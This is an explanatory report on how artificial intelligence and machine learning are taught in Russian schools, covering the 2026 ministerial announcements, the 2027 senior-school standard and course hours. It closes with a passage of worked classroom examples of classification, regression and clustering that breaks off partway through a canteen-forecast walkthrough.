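# Artificial intelligence and machine learning in Russian schools: the 2026 announcements and the 2027 curriculum

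## What did the minister announce, and how does Russia decide what schools teach?

Russian schools teach artificial intelligence (AI) as part of computer science (*informatika*). On 6 August 2026 the education minister, Sergei Kravtsov, said this would continue in the 2026/27 school year. He said that from 1 September 2027 pupils in the last two grades would be able to study machine learning and neural networks in more depth. He added that AI would not replace ordinary teaching and that the ministry had no plans for a separate compulsory AI subject.

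AI is the widest of these terms. It covers computer systems that perform tasks for which people use their intelligence, such as translating a text or recognising a voice. Machine learning is the group of methods behind most of today's AI, in which a program finds a rule from examples instead of being given the rule. For instance, a programmer could list the signs of a junk email, or give a program thousands of messages that people have already sorted and let it find the signs. A neural network is a machine-learning model made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by numerical weights, adds up the results and passes a new number on. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers fit the examples.

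### One press release, two reports

The press service of the Ministry of Education (Minprosveshcheniya, here "the ministry") issued the statement, and at least two outlets carried it within about an hour of each other. Парламентская газета's *Кравцов* (2026) is a short item in Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the newspaper of Russia's parliament. Life.ru's *От нейросетей до собственных систем* (2026) comes from a news site that receives financial support from the Ministry of Digital Development. Both quote Kravtsov in identical words about teaching pupils to use modern technology "safely and consciously" and to look critically at its results. Parlamentskaya Gazeta links to the ministry's release as its source. Because both outlets were working from the same text, their agreement is weak confirmation.

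They match closely on the current school year. Pupils learn what AI and machine learning are and where people use them. Those who take advanced computer science also do standard data-analysis tasks and study how AI works, what it can do and its limits.

The two reports describe mostly different changes for 2027. Парламентская газета reports that lessons in mathematics, biology, chemistry and physics will become more applied for senior pupils, and that the ministry will add skills in working with AI to the cross-subject outcomes, the skills a standard requires of every pupil across all subjects. It does not mention building neural networks. Life.ru reports that senior pupils will be able to study how to create and train neural networks, the basics of machine learning, and the workings of AI agents (systems that carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as search or code).

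These promises differ in strength. A cross-subject outcome applies to all pupils, whatever they specialise in. The Life.ru sentence uses the verb *smogut*, "will be able to", so pupils may do this but don't have to. Later coverage made only the more modest claim about all pupils. РИА Новости's *Все старшеклассники с 2027 года будут осваивать искусственный интеллект* (2026), an October item from the state news agency RIA Novosti, says everyone in grades 10 and 11 will learn to *apply* AI in their studies and in life. Applying a tool is much less than training one, and a reader of the August headlines could easily have missed the difference.

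Each report also has details that the other lacks. Parlamentskaya Gazeta includes Kravtsov's warning about pupils who hand all their schoolwork to a neural network. Life.ru mentions AI textbooks for grades 5–9, a new AI section in the national school olympiad (a subject competition for pupils), and guidance that the ministry has prepared for teachers. It also reports the minister's statement that schools already use machine translation and speech and image recognition, but does not specify how many schools do so or in which lessons.

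Most of the teaching about AI happens in computer science, but pupils may also meet the topic in other subjects. On 9 October, РИА Новости's *Тему ИИ включат в программы некоторых школьных предметов, заявил Кравцов* (2026) listed three whose programmes include it: labour, biology, and a course on security and the defence of the homeland.

### From a ministry order to a lesson

Russian schools have eleven grades, which pupils attend from about age seven to seventeen or eighteen. The federal education law, *Об образовании в Российской Федерации* (2012), divides them into three stages: primary (grades 1–4), basic (grades 5–9) and secondary (grades 10 and 11, the "senior classes"). Pupils sit state examinations at the end of grade 9, and many then leave for vocational colleges. The ministry is responsible for schools and those colleges, while a different ministry oversees universities.

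The ministry exercises much of its power over schools through orders issued under the education law. For instance, *Об утверждении Порядка организации и осуществления образовательной деятельности по основным общеобразовательным программам* (2021), an order issued that March, set out how schools organise their general teaching. What schools teach also starts with an order, which approves a federal state educational standard (FGOS in its Russian initials).

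An older version of the standard for grades 10 and 11, Минобрнауки России's *Федеральный государственный образовательный стандарт среднего общего образования*, defines it as a set of requirements that a school must meet when it carries out its programme for those grades, which makes it different from a syllabus. Under Article 11 of the education law, standards are meant to keep education uniform across the country, make each stage of school follow on from the one before, and leave room for variety, including programmes of different difficulty for pupils with different needs. There is some tension between uniformity and variety, and teaching one subject at two levels is a way to accommodate both.

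For pupils, the important part of a standard is its list of outcomes. Subject outcomes set out what a pupil must know and be able to do in one subject, such as computer science. Cross-subject outcomes cover skills that no single teacher is responsible for, such as judging whether information is reliable. Neither kind of outcome specifies how many lessons a teacher should spend on a topic.

The ministry's federal programme turns a standard into topics and hours for each subject. The ministry used to publish model programmes, which schools could adapt, until an amending law of September 2022, *О внесении изменений в Федеральный закон "Об образовании в Российской Федерации"* (2022), wrote binding ones into the education law. Each school still draws up its own programme, but its content and results may not fall below the federal ones. In a few subjects, including Russian and history, the amendment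 requires schools to teach directly from the federal text. Computer science was not one of those subjects in the 2022 wording, so a teacher could do more with neural networks than the federal minimum if the school found the time.

State schools choose their textbooks from a federal list that the ministry controls. A publisher prepares a book to fit the standard and the programme, experts review it, and the ministry decides whether to list it. Listing allows schools to use a book but doesn't supply copies, so Life.ru's report that AI textbooks for grades 5–9 are already on the list doesn't mean that schools have them.

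Suppose the ministry wants every sixteen-year-old to be able to explain why a neural network makes mistakes. It adds this to the subject outcomes for computer science. Officials and specialists then revise the federal programme, placing the topic in grade 10 and giving it, say, three hours. Authors write a chapter, reviewers read it, and the ministry lists the book. The school fits the three hours into its own plan, and a teacher who may never have studied the topic teaches it. A minister can announce the new topic in much the same words at any of these stages, including the first.

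### Basic and advanced levels

In the senior classes, pupils take a subject at either the basic or the advanced level. The advanced level has more hours and is more demanding. It is a separate version of the course with its own subject outcomes, not an optional addition to the basic one.

The new standard for grades 10 and 11, which applies from 1 September 2027 (the "2027 standard"), keeps this arrangement. Its compulsory list has 16 subjects, including computer science, each taught at one of the two levels, according to Карпова (2026), *Минпросвещения утвердило обязательные школьные предметы в 10-11-х классах*, on the state broadcaster's site Vesti.ru. Three of the 16 (a second foreign language, the native language, and native-language literature) are in fact available on request, where the school can provide them. Pupils may take every subject at the basic level or take advanced study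 in one of six profiles, which are groupings such as "technological" or "humanities", according to Шафирко (2026), *В России утвердили новый стандарт обучения для старших классов*, on the same site.

All senior pupils must study computer science, but how much AI it includes depends heavily on the level. In the minister's account of 2026/27, everyone hears what machine learning is, but only the advanced group works on data. The claim that "Russian pupils will study neural networks" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which pupils.

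Specialists in teaching methods were working on this before the announcement. In 2024 Каракозов, Самохвалова and Рыжова proposed a scheme for building the basics of AI into the existing computer science course for the senior classes, at both levels, in *Имплементация основ искусственного интеллекта в курс информатики среднего общего образования*. A journal article by Самылкина, Костенко and Волынчук (2026), *Обновление учебного предмета «Информатика» на базовом и углубленном уровне изучения*, deals with revising the subject outcomes themselves. The second author, Maxim Kostenko, heads the Lednev Institute of Content and Teaching Methods and has explained the new standard to the press, so the article is more useful for understanding what the standard's supporters intend than as an outside judgement of it.

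### Subjects and extracurricular courses

A subject has a place in the ordinary timetable, subject outcomes in the standard and, usually, marks. An extracurricular course (*vneurochnaya deyatelnost*) is also part of the school's programme, but it takes place outside that timetable, and the standard contains no subject outcomes for it. It is therefore easier to introduce, because nobody has to take an hour from a subject such as physics or rewrite the standard.

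Schools could already teach AI as an extracurricular course before the minister's announcement. *Рабочая программа курса внеурочной деятельности «Искусственный интеллект»* (2024), a programme for one such course, sets out content grade by grade for the basic school, starting with grade 5, when pupils are ten or eleven.

The distinction also bears on what Kravtsov ruled out on 6 August, because the two reports word it differently. Парламентская газета reports that he denied any move towards "compulsory lessons" on AI, while Life.ru reports that he ruled out a "separate compulsory subject". Both are paraphrases. The difference began to matter on 21 August, when the ministry announced plans for a course on AI and information security in every school, as reported in РИА Новости's *В российских школах хотят ввести курс по ИИ и информбезопасности* (2026). An extracurricular course is compatible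 with Life.ru's wording but harder to reconcile with Парламентская газета's, at least if pupils have to attend.

*Российским школьникам расскажут о рисках использования ИИ* (Мамров, 2026) reported that Minister Kravtsov called the new course a "separate subject" in an interview on 1 September. By 11 November, the business newspaper Vedomosti was describing it as extracurricular, for grades 5–11, in *Кравцов объявил о введении курса по ИИ в школах* (Ведомости, 2026). The later description is more reliable, because officials use "subject" and "lesson" loosely in conversation, and the words carry legal weight only in the standard and the programmes.

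### Still a draft on 6 August

The statement described teaching in 2026/27 under documents already in force, but what it said about 2027 depended on a standard the ministry had not yet approved.

The ministry's council on educational standards had backed a draft in the winter. On 5 July, *Новый стандарт для 10-11 классов появится в школах в 2027 году* (2026), in the Russian government's newspaper Российская газета, reported Kravtsov as saying that approval would come that month, but it did not. Vesti.ru reported the approval only on 17 September, six weeks after the minister's statement, in an article by Шафирко based on a RIA Novosti item that cited the ministry's order.

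The delay probably changed little in substance, since a draft that has passed the council is already well developed. But the August reports describe what pupils will study from 2027 as settled, even though the ministry could still have altered the text on that day.

The federal programme and the textbook were also unfinished. On 11 September, deputy minister Olga Koludarova told a forum of physics teachers in St Petersburg about changes to the federal programme for grades 10 and 11 that give more weight to natural science and engineering. *Новые стандарты старшей школы* (2026), an article in the teachers' newspaper Учительская газета, described the programme as under revision, with the same starting date as the standard. On 20 November, a little over nine months before the first lessons under the new rules, Kravtsov said that the Russian Academy of Sciences and the technology company Yandex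 were still developing the state computer science textbook that will contain the sections on AI (Кондратьева, 2026, *Школьники в РФ будут изучать искусственный интеллект в курсе информатики*).

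## What are pupils taught about AI in the 2026/27 school year?

Most pupils learn little about AI in compulsory lessons. Computer science becomes compulsory in grade 7, but neither "artificial intelligence" nor "machine learning" appears in the federal programme for the basic course in grades 7–9. Pupils who take the advanced course in grades 10 and 11 study both subjects, but only in a few lessons of the 272-hour course.

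| Grades | Level | Hours a week | Total hours | AI content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | no compulsory computer science | – | – | none in this subject |
| 7–9 | basic | 1 | 102 | not named; pupils meet some tools that rely on it |
| 7–9 | advanced | 2 | 204 | nearly the same topics, with more time for additions |
| 10–11 | basic | 1 | 68 | what AI can and cannot do |
| 10–11 | advanced | 4 | 272 | data analysis, machine learning, AI tools, neural networks |

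### Grades 7–9: the tools without the name

The basic course takes one hour a week, and much of it covers number systems, logic, simple programs and spreadsheets. The federal programme, *Информатика. 7–9 классы (базовый уровень)*, comes closest to AI in a six-hour grade 7 topic on text documents, which includes "Voice input of text. Optical recognition of text. Computer translation." Modern versions of all three rely on machine learning, but the programme presents them as features of office software. Pupils should "use the intelligent features of modern text-processing systems". The four recommended exercises cover typing, formatting, inserting tables and pictures, and citing sources, and none involves a translator or speech recognition.

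Grade 9 pupils hear about big data, which the programme describes as internet data, especially from social networks. The same three-hour topic covers IP addresses, online security and cyberbullying. A two-hour topic on control systems presents self-driving vehicles, a car factory's welding line and automatic home heating as examples of robotic systems. Pupils also try out a teaching environment for programming moving robots, but the programme doesn't cover how a vehicle learns to recognise a pedestrian.

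Teachers have little reason to spend longer on these topics. The programme ends with a list of what the grade 9 state exam covers. The list includes searching by image but leaves out voice input, text recognition, computer translation, big data and self-driving vehicles.

The course lays some groundwork for machine learning. Ninth-graders work with graphs and trees and write programs that process lists of numbers. They also learn the stages of computer modelling, which are much the same as those of training a neural network: stating the problem, building a mathematical model, programming it, testing it, running an experiment and refining the model.

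### What a willing teacher can add

In *Методические рекомендации по изучению основ искусственного интеллекта*, an official guide for computer science teachers, Самылкина and Салахова (2025) write that the one-hour course is too full for separate AI topics. Teachers can only touch on AI through examples, such as comparing "search" with "intelligent search", or having the class generate a picture and then explain how the program did it. Pupils at the basic level who want more have to rely on projects, excursions and quizzes.

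According to the same guide, AI is also a mandatory part of the course, based on an analysis of the federal programmes for both levels. The basic programme supports this only if computer translation and image search count as teaching about AI. But according to another passage in the guide, how much a basic-level class covers will depend on the pupils and the teacher's choices.

Schools can also offer an advanced course in grades 7–9, taking the second weekly hour from the part of the timetable they fill themselves. According to Самылкина and Салахова, the two levels have almost the same content, and the extra hour gives pupils more problems and practical work. To include AI, the guide suggests that a lesson on graphs can lead to decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, and a lesson on modelling can include the mathematical model of a neural network. Pupils can also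 practise writing instructions for chatbots and learn the difference between information, knowledge, data and big data.

Some of the suggested exercises are good. In one, pupils point a phone camera at their computer science textbook and search by image, then change the angle and the lighting and work out what affects the results. The guide then explains that a face recognition system locates the face, measures its features and the distances between them, and checks that the picture is good enough to process. In another exercise, pupils use the Yandex search engine's AI mode to write up to two pages on Soviet computers, and must name their sources. The guide warns that such tools often cite sources unreliably, so a person has to check them.

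A third exercise is out of date. Pupils ask a voice assistant a question in the style of the computer scientist Terry Winograd, with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people. Humans use common sense to tell who is meant, and the guide uses the exercise to show that programs don't understand meaning. But chatbots have answered most such questions correctly for several years, so a class that tries it now may well conclude the opposite.

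### The extracurricular alternative

Pupils can learn far more about AI in an extracurricular course, if their school offers one. The 2024 programme for such a course recommends 136 hours over grades 5–9, more than the 102 hours of the whole basic computer science course. Grades 5 and 6 get half an hour a week, and grades 7–9 get an hour.

In grade 5 the course covers what AI is, how computers process images and speech, and whether AI is conscious. Grade 6 covers ethics, leaks of personal data and bias. The technical part starts in grade 7, when pupils learn how a neural network is built and study three kinds of machine learning. In supervised learning, the examples come with the right answers. In unsupervised learning, the program looks for groups or patterns without being given answers. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. Pupils also follow a project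 from defining the task and collecting data to training and testing a model. Grade 9 focuses on making text, images, sound and video with AI. Two further modules, on programming and the mathematics of machine learning, are for pupils who study the course in more depth.

Schools may also run the course as an elective within the timetable, and may shorten it to 102 hours. A twelve-year-old who takes it could therefore know more about neural networks than a fifteen-year-old who has had only the compulsory lessons.

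### Grades 10 and 11: two very different courses

At the basic level, senior pupils still have one hour a week. The draft *Рабочая программа по информатике для 10 и 11 классов, базовый уровень* by Муль (2025), a computer science teacher in Novosibirsk, allots 34 hours to each grade. The current standard requires these pupils to understand the possibilities and limits of AI in various fields, but not to be able to use AI tools, as Самылкина and colleagues point out in their article on revising the subject outcomes. The 2027 standard adds this requirement. For example, a pupil might now have to explain why a translation program mistranslates an idiom, but wouldn't have to show that they can use one to get a good translation.

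The advanced course has four times as many hours. In grade 10 pupils spend eight of them on data analysis, and about three of the eight are practical work. They learn four typical tasks:

- forecasting a value;
- classification, which puts items into known categories;
- clustering, which finds groups that nobody has defined in advance;
- spotting unusual cases.

Pupils also learn the order of steps in working with data: collect it, clean it and check its quality, choose or build a model, transform and display the data, and interpret the results. The same topic covers big data and machine learning.

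Most of the practical work uses spreadsheets. Pupils calculate how closely two sets of numbers are related, fit a trend line and use it to make a forecast. This is a very simple case of machine learning. Suppose a pupil has records of the outdoor temperature, x, and a school's heating use, y. The spreadsheet chooses a and b in the line y = ax + b to minimise the sum of the squared differences between the line and the real values of y. The pupil can then use tomorrow's temperature to forecast heating use. Training a neural network uses the same idea, but a network may have millions or billions of numbers to adjust, and the relationship need not be a straight line.

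Grade 11 pupils study AI as a separate topic in a unit on modelling. The topic covers machine translation, speech and face recognition, self-learning systems, AI in games, teaching and robotics, and finally neural networks. By the end of the course, pupils should understand the main principles of how AI works, know its possibilities and limits, and have an idea of the tasks machine learning solves. The programme doesn't require them to train a neural network.

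The list is long for the time available. One school's plan for 2025/26 included one lesson on machine learning in grade 10, and one lesson and one practical session on AI tools in grade 11. Together these made up three of the course's 272 lessons, or about 1%. The plan also included four lessons on HTML, the language used to lay out web pages. Other schools may divide the time differently, since teachers can rearrange topics and use reserve hours.

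The ministry's August statement about advanced pupils, as Life.ru reported it, was therefore accurate, but it did not indicate how few lessons were involved.

The optional state exam in computer science at the end of school also tests the steps of data analysis, according to *Навигатор самостоятельной подготовки к ЕГЭ-2026*, a revision guide on the site of the institute that develops the exam. Pupils who want to study computing at university therefore have a practical reason to learn data analysis well.

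### AI in other subjects

At a forum on 9 October, Minister Kravtsov said that AI also appears in labour, biology and security lessons, and that primary pupils meet it in "the surrounding world", a course on nature and society. РИА Новости quoted him but gave no grades, hours or topics. Its headline used the future tense ("will include"), while Kravtsov spoke of topics already in the programmes.

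The claim about primary school is the weakest. Kravtsov described it as introducing children to "the technologies that surround" them, which could include voice assistants but may not refer to AI at all. The claim is plausible for the other three subjects but rests on the minister's word. Kravtsov also said that the concept of AI is part of computer science, which is true of the senior classes but not of the basic programme for grades 7–9. His claim could be similarly loose for biology or labour, where a single mention of a diagnostic program or an industrial robot would make it true.

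The extracurricular programme gives some idea of what such lessons might contain. It links its modules on ecology and healthcare to biology, and those on industry and healthcare to technology, which schools now call labour. Pupils learn, for instance, how AI helps doctors with diagnosis and factories with quality control. But a link to biology in an AI course doesn't show that biology teachers spend any time on AI.

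### The olympiad

The All-Russian School Olympiad in computer science now has four separate contests, called profiles: programming, AI, information security and robotics. Самылкина and colleagues recommend that schools use extracurricular time to prepare pupils for them. Doing well can help a pupil get into university, and their article mentions the information security contest as an alternative route to admission.

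The first round of the AI contest is open to young pupils. One school's timetable, *Программа проведения школьного этапа всероссийской олимпиады школьников по информатике*, scheduled it for 20 October 2025. Pupils in grades 5–7 could take it in a classroom, and anyone in grades 5–11 could take it at home between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m.

Preparation for the AI contest is more technical than anything in the basic course. Самылкина and Салахова call extended study of Python for the contest, along with robotics, the most serious addition to the advanced course in grades 7–9. They say that most schools set aside separate time for this from the hours they control. An appendix on organising courses for AI olympiads starts on page 45 of the 78-page guide, so a good part of the official advice on teaching AI is about preparing competitors. This advice suits keen pupils but doesn't help a class that has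 only one hour a week, already full.

### The profile announced in May

In May 2026 Kravtsov announced an "Artificial Intelligence" profile that would join advanced computer science for senior pupils from 1 September 2026, according to www1.ru's *Neural Networks in Textbooks*. The profile grew out of the olympiad contest, which www1.ru called one of the most in demand without giving the number of entrants. Pupils would learn the principles of neural networks and how to check AI answers for errors, and the ministry might later extend the programme to more pupils.

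It is unclear what "profile" means here. In the olympiad, a profile is a contest, and in the senior classes it is normally one of the groupings for advanced study. A profile within a single subject fits neither meaning, and www1.ru doesn't mention an order, a number of hours or a list of topics that would explain it.

There is little sign that the announcement changed what schools had to teach. The 2027 standard was not yet in force. The advanced programme already covered neural networks and the limits of AI, so a school could teach most of what the minister described without changing its lessons. Life.ru reported that the ministry's account of the school year, issued in August, placed the AI profile in the olympiad and did not include one in its description of advanced computer science for 2026/27. The same article included the site's earlier report that a new profile would bring AI into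 lessons that September, but did not mention the difference.

Some schools may have responded by adding an elective or more olympiad preparation, which they were already free to do. In other schools, the advanced computer science course that began on 1 September 2026 was probably the same as the year before.

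## What changes for senior pupils in September 2027, and for whom?

Pupils who start grade 10 on 1 September 2027 will be the first to study under the new standard, and all of them will have to learn to use AI tools. Only those who take advanced computer science will study machine learning in depth. Pupils now in grade 10 will finish school under the old standard.

### The order and its dates

The ministry approved the standard in order no. 414, dated 11 June 2026. The Ministry of Justice registered the order on 17 September under no. 88304, and news sites reported the approval that evening. In Russia, ministry orders that affect people's rights have no legal force until the Ministry of Justice registers them.

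The order's June date seems inconsistent with the minister's statements at the time. On 20 June Kravtsov said that the ministry expected to approve the draft in July, according to Шевченко, in *С 1 сентября 2027 года в РФ введут новый стандарт*. On 5 July he again promised approval that month, although the order was dated more than three weeks earlier. He may have meant registration, or the ministry may have kept the June date while it continued editing the text. A signed order probably existed when he described the 2027 lessons on 6 August, but it didn't yet bind any school.

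The draft was public by 8 January 2026, when Самылкина and colleagues consulted it in the ministry's online document bank. AI was only one reason for rewriting the standard, and probably not the main one. Maxim Kostenko, one of Самылкина's co-authors, told Российская газета in July that the revision of the programmes focused on the natural sciences. He attributed the science changes to a November 2024 government plan for improving mathematics and science teaching, which runs to 2030.

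The old standard dates from May 2012. Officials amended it eight times, most recently in February 2025. Under the new order, a pupil's standard depends on the year they enter grade 10, so nobody switches standards halfway through the senior classes.

### The federal programme was still a draft in October

Teachers also need a federal programme that matches the new standard. The existing programme for grades 10 and 11 dates from May 2023, and in October 2026 the ministry drafted an order to bring it into line.

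Российская газета reported on 11 October that the draft revises nine subjects: computer science (at both levels), Russian, literature, geography, mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, and the course on security and the defence of the homeland. The draft also adds sample timetables for pupils who take everything at the basic level. The ministry plans for the order to take effect on 1 September 2027 and to cover pupils admitted from the 2027/28 school year, according to *Рабочие программы среднего общего образования обновят в РФ к новому учебному году* (Агентство «Москва», 2026).

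As of early December 2026, there is no confirmation that the ministry has adopted this order. It may matter more to teachers than the standard itself, because the standard requires pupils to be able to use AI software in computer science, but only the programme will show how many lessons the topic gets and which other topics lose time. For now, a school planning its 2027 timetable has to work from a draft.

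### What every pupil must learn

The change that affects every senior pupil is the new cross-subject outcome on applying AI. Kostenko told РИА Новости that it requires schools to create the conditions for pupils to leave understanding the basic principles of AI and able to use AI tools in their studies and everyday life.

This duty is broad but weak, because no particular teacher is responsible for it. A history teacher could have a class compare a chatbot's account of a battle with the textbook, and a physics teacher could have pupils look for the mistake in a generated solution. But both could also assume that the computer science teacher is covering it. State exams each cover a single subject, so a pupil's skill with AI tools is unlikely to affect any mark seen outside the school.

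The standard also requires pupils to learn to work systematically with information, to develop and present digital projects, and to respect legal and moral norms when they communicate online, according to *Старшеклассников Амурской области научат применять искусственный интеллект* (Амурская правда, 2026), an article in a regional newspaper from Russia's Far East. Schools can probably meet the AI requirement most easily through a project, because pupils can use an AI tool for part of the work and then explain what they did with its answers.

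### Basic computer science: new skills in the same hour

The new subject outcome for basic computer science is that pupils can use AI tools and understand their limits. It covers only routine study tasks and involves no programming. Самылкина and colleagues have in mind generative systems, which produce text or images, and recommendation systems, which select items for a user.

For example, a pupil might ask a chatbot to turn a page of biology notes into ten test questions, then check the questions against the textbook. The pupil doesn't need to know how to train a model or write code.

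The paper suggests using simplified versions of two Russian chatbots, GigaChat and YandexGPT, which pupils can open without registering. It also advises teachers to set up several classroom accounts that aren't linked to any particular person. It argues for the new outcome on the grounds that pupils already use such services on their own, so schools should make that use more systematic and teach pupils to use them safely, ethically and legally.

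That argument is reasonable, but it also shows how modest the requirement is. Many sixteen-year-olds could already meet it when they start grade 10. The useful part is learning when to distrust an answer, and whether pupils learn this depends on how the teacher uses the lesson.

The basic course still has one hour a week, so the revision also removed or reduced some topics:

- The Hamming code, which adds check digits to data so that a computer can find and correct an error, is now only for the advanced level.
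- Detailed database skills are also only for the advanced level. The authors write that a one-hour subject can't realistically teach them.
- Trace tables, in which pupils write down by hand how each variable changes as a program runs, are gone. The authors consider them a relic of the 1990s, when pupils learned programming without computers.
- Information security now covers a few current threats and how to counter them, along with the protection of personal data. The old wording described the skills of a specialist.

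The revision also adds a requirement that pupils be able to use browsers and search engines, and to work out how long a file takes to transfer when its size or the connection changes. It adds the programming language of 1C, a Russian business software company, to the recommended languages at both levels. It also specifies agent-based, system-dynamics and discrete-event methods of computer simulation.

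The simulation methods are an odd choice for a course that has no time for the Hamming code. The stated reason for including them is that some senior pupils carry out research projects at universities and technology centres, where they can use Russian simulation software. Most pupils who have one lesson a week won't do such a project.

These details come from the draft order, so the approved text may differ in places. The article's abstract calls the new wording "approved", but the article cites the draft, and the journal accepted it on 25 May, before the date on order no. 414. The central change is more certain because Kostenko described the matching cross-subject outcome in October, after the approval.

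### All subjects at the basic level, or a profile

The new standard also drops the current requirement that senior pupils take at least two advanced subjects. From 2027 they may take every subject at the basic level.

Kostenko's explanation, which Российская газета reported in July, is about access to grade 10. Schools may select pupils for advanced study, for instance by testing them. If every place in grade 10 involves advanced study, a school can use selection to turn away pupils who have a right to secondary education. Under a plan with only basic subjects, these pupils can enter without a test.

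This is good for pupils who might otherwise have had to leave after grade 9, but it could work against the ministry's aims for AI. A pupil without strong preferences used to need two advanced subjects, one of which might have been computer science, and can now choose none. It is hard to predict how many will, and some of those pupils would never have picked computer science anyway.

Pupils who do want advanced study choose one of six profiles:

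- agrotechnological
- natural science
- humanities
- socio-economic
- technological
- universal

The list of profiles is the same as before, but schools will be able to create narrower classes within a profile. The technological profile could include an IT or bioengineering class, and the humanities profile a class for future journalists. The extra courses for these classes come from the part of the programme that the school decides together with pupils and parents.

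Амурская правда reported that a profile timetable must include at least 13 subjects, with at least two at the advanced level, and may not exceed 37 hours a week. The standard lists 16 subjects, three of them optional. The other 13 match the reported minimum and include computer science, so it is always part of the timetable.

Choosing the technological profile does not guarantee advanced computer science either. The profile requires only two advanced subjects, which in an engineering class could be mathematics and physics. A pupil who wants to study machine learning therefore has to check which subjects a particular class takes at the advanced level. A small school with a single grade 10 class may offer no choice.

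### Three pupils compared

Dasha and Ilya, two hypothetical pupils, enter grade 10 in September 2027. Dasha takes computer science at the basic level, for one hour a week, and Ilya takes it at the advanced level, for four. A third, Marat, is already in grade 10 and takes the basic course.

To compare their total hours, we need the number of teaching weeks. The standard sets the total load at between 2,312 and 2,516 hours over two years. The lower figure is for schools with a five-day week, where the limit is 34 hours a week, and the upper one is for schools with a six-day week, where it is 37. Both give the same answer:

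2,312 ÷ 34 = 68 weeks, and 2,516 ÷ 37 = 68 weeks.

Dasha therefore has 1 × 68 = 68 hours of computer science over the two years, and Ilya has 4 × 68 = 272.

| | Dasha | Ilya | Marat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters grade 10 | September 2027 | September 2027 | September 2026 |
| Standard | 2027 | 2027 | 2012, as amended |
| Computer science level | basic | advanced | basic |
| Hours over two years | 68 | 272 | 68 |
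| Must learn to apply AI tools | yes | yes | no |
| Machine learning in depth | no | yes | no |
| Leaves school | 2029 | 2029 | 2028 |

Over two years, Ilya has 204 more hours of computer science than Dasha, and by the middle of grade 10 he will have had as many lessons as she gets in total. If their school has a five-day week and both have a full timetable, computer science takes up about 3% of her lessons and 12% of his. These figures assume that the revised programme keeps the current one hour a week for Dasha and four for Ilya, which the ministry could still change.

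The difference in content is just as large, though both pupils study AI at school. Dasha has to use AI software sensibly and know its limits. Ilya also has to analyse data and work with ready-made neural network software, if the approved standard follows the draft.

Marat has as many hours as Dasha, but he only has to understand what AI can and cannot do. His school may still teach him to use a chatbot, since the old standard doesn't forbid it. He also had to choose two advanced subjects, which Dasha doesn't have to do.

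The ministry has confirmed that the new standard won't apply to pupils who enter grade 11 in 2027, according to РИА Новости's *Новый образовательный стандарт не коснется 11-классников в 2027 году* (2026). Three days later, the same agency reported that all pupils in grades 10 and 11 would learn to apply AI from 1 September 2027, but that date is a year too early for grade 11. Only grade 10 will follow the new standard in 2027/28, so a computer science teacher who teaches both grades will have to work from two sets of requirements. Both grades will follow it from September 2028.

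Dasha and Ilya will be among its first graduates in 2029, before the standard's requirements for a full set of classroom equipment take effect on 1 September 2030.

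## What will the advanced course ask pupils to do with machine learning?

Pupils who start advanced computer science in September 2027 will probably have to do data-analysis projects and use existing neural network software. The current course mostly requires them to understand how such things work. The draft requirements are more modest than some of the August headlines suggested. They don't clearly require pupils to train a neural network, and they don't mention AI agents.

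The article by Самылкина and colleagues gives the fullest account of these requirements, taken from the draft standard. It is not confirmed that the approved order kept the same wording. Reports since the approval, such as РИА Новости's, have focused mostly on what applies to every pupil.

### From understanding to doing

The draft puts AI and data analysis in the part of the course on the theory of computer science. It requires advanced pupils to:

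- understand what machine learning contributes to AI, and have an idea of the main data-analysis tasks (classification, clustering and regression);
- carry out the stages of a data-analysis task in practice;
- choose a type of data model that suits the task;
- understand how "intelligent systems" work and be able to create them;
- use ready-made libraries and the best-known AI algorithms, including software for neural networks.

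Most of these topics are already in the existing advanced programme, which covers classification, clustering and the stages of working with data, largely through spreadsheets. Самылкина and colleagues say the main change is that pupils must now solve such problems with software. They want advanced pupils to use AI services confidently for search, analysis, automating work and writing code, and to have basic programming skills of their own.

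The most ambitious requirement in the list is to "create" an intelligent system, but such a system doesn't have to involve machine learning. An expert system, for instance, applies rules written by a person. A pupil could write a program that identifies a tree's species by asking whether it has needles, whether it drops them in winter, and so on. That would arguably meet the requirement without any training on examples.

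The article also lists prototypes that pupils in specialised classes have built: recommendation systems, expert systems, chatbots, robots, and programs that use neural network models others have already trained. So when Life.ru reported in August that pupils would be able to study creating and training neural networks, it was describing something the draft allows but does not clearly require. The federal programme could settle this by setting aside lessons for it.

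### Classification, regression and clustering

The draft names these three tasks, and each is easy to try with data from a school. The examples here are illustrations and do not come from a Russian textbook.

For classification, suppose a biology class measures 20 birch leaves and 20 willow leaves. A typical birch leaf is 5 cm long and 4 cm wide, and a typical willow leaf is 10 cm long and 1.5 cm wide. A pupil then finds a leaf that is 9 cm long and 2 cm wide. A simple program gives it the label of the nearest typical leaf. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new leaf is about 1.1 cm from the typical willow leaf and 4.5 cm from the typical birch leaf, so the program labels it "willow". It would also label an oak leaf of that size "willow", because it has only two labels.

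Regression means predicting a number, as pupils already do with trend lines. Suppose a school canteen wants to know how many lunches to cook. On three days, 400, 440 and 480 pupils came to school, and the canteen served 310, 325 and 370 lunches. The best-fitting straight line is:

lunches = 0.75 × pupils + 5

On a day with 460 pupils, the canteen should therefore expect to serve about 350 lunches.

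For clustering, where the groups aren't known beforehand, suppose a school librarian has counted how many novels and how many reference books each of six pupils borrowed in a year:

| Pupil | Novels | Reference books |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 2 |
| C | 11 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 8 |
| E | 2 | 9 |
| F | 0 | 7 |

A program can look for two groups by starting with any two pupils' records as provisional centres. It assigns every pupil to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In this example, it ends with A, B and C around (11, 1), and D, E and F around (1, 8).

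The program doesn't name the groups. A person has to look at the figures and decide, perhaps wrongly, that one group reads for pleasure and the other for homework. A person also chose the number of groups. If the librarian asks for three, the program will split the same six pupils into three, whether or not that makes sense.

### A canteen forecast from start to finish

The canteen forecast shows what it means to carry out the stages of data analysis in practice, as the draft requires.

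**Collecting.** The pupil gathers records for 60 school days: how many pupils came, how many lunches the canteen served, the day of the week and the main dish. If the canteen ran out of food on some days, it served fewer lunches than pupils wanted, and a model trained on those days will underestimate how much food to cook.

**Cleaning.** Some records will be missing or wrong. If somebody typed 4,800 pupils instead of 480 in the three-day example, the best-fitting line would become almost flat, and the forecast for a day with 460 pupils would drop from 350 lunches to 318. The pupil can correct the figure from the class registers or leave that day out, but should write down which they did.

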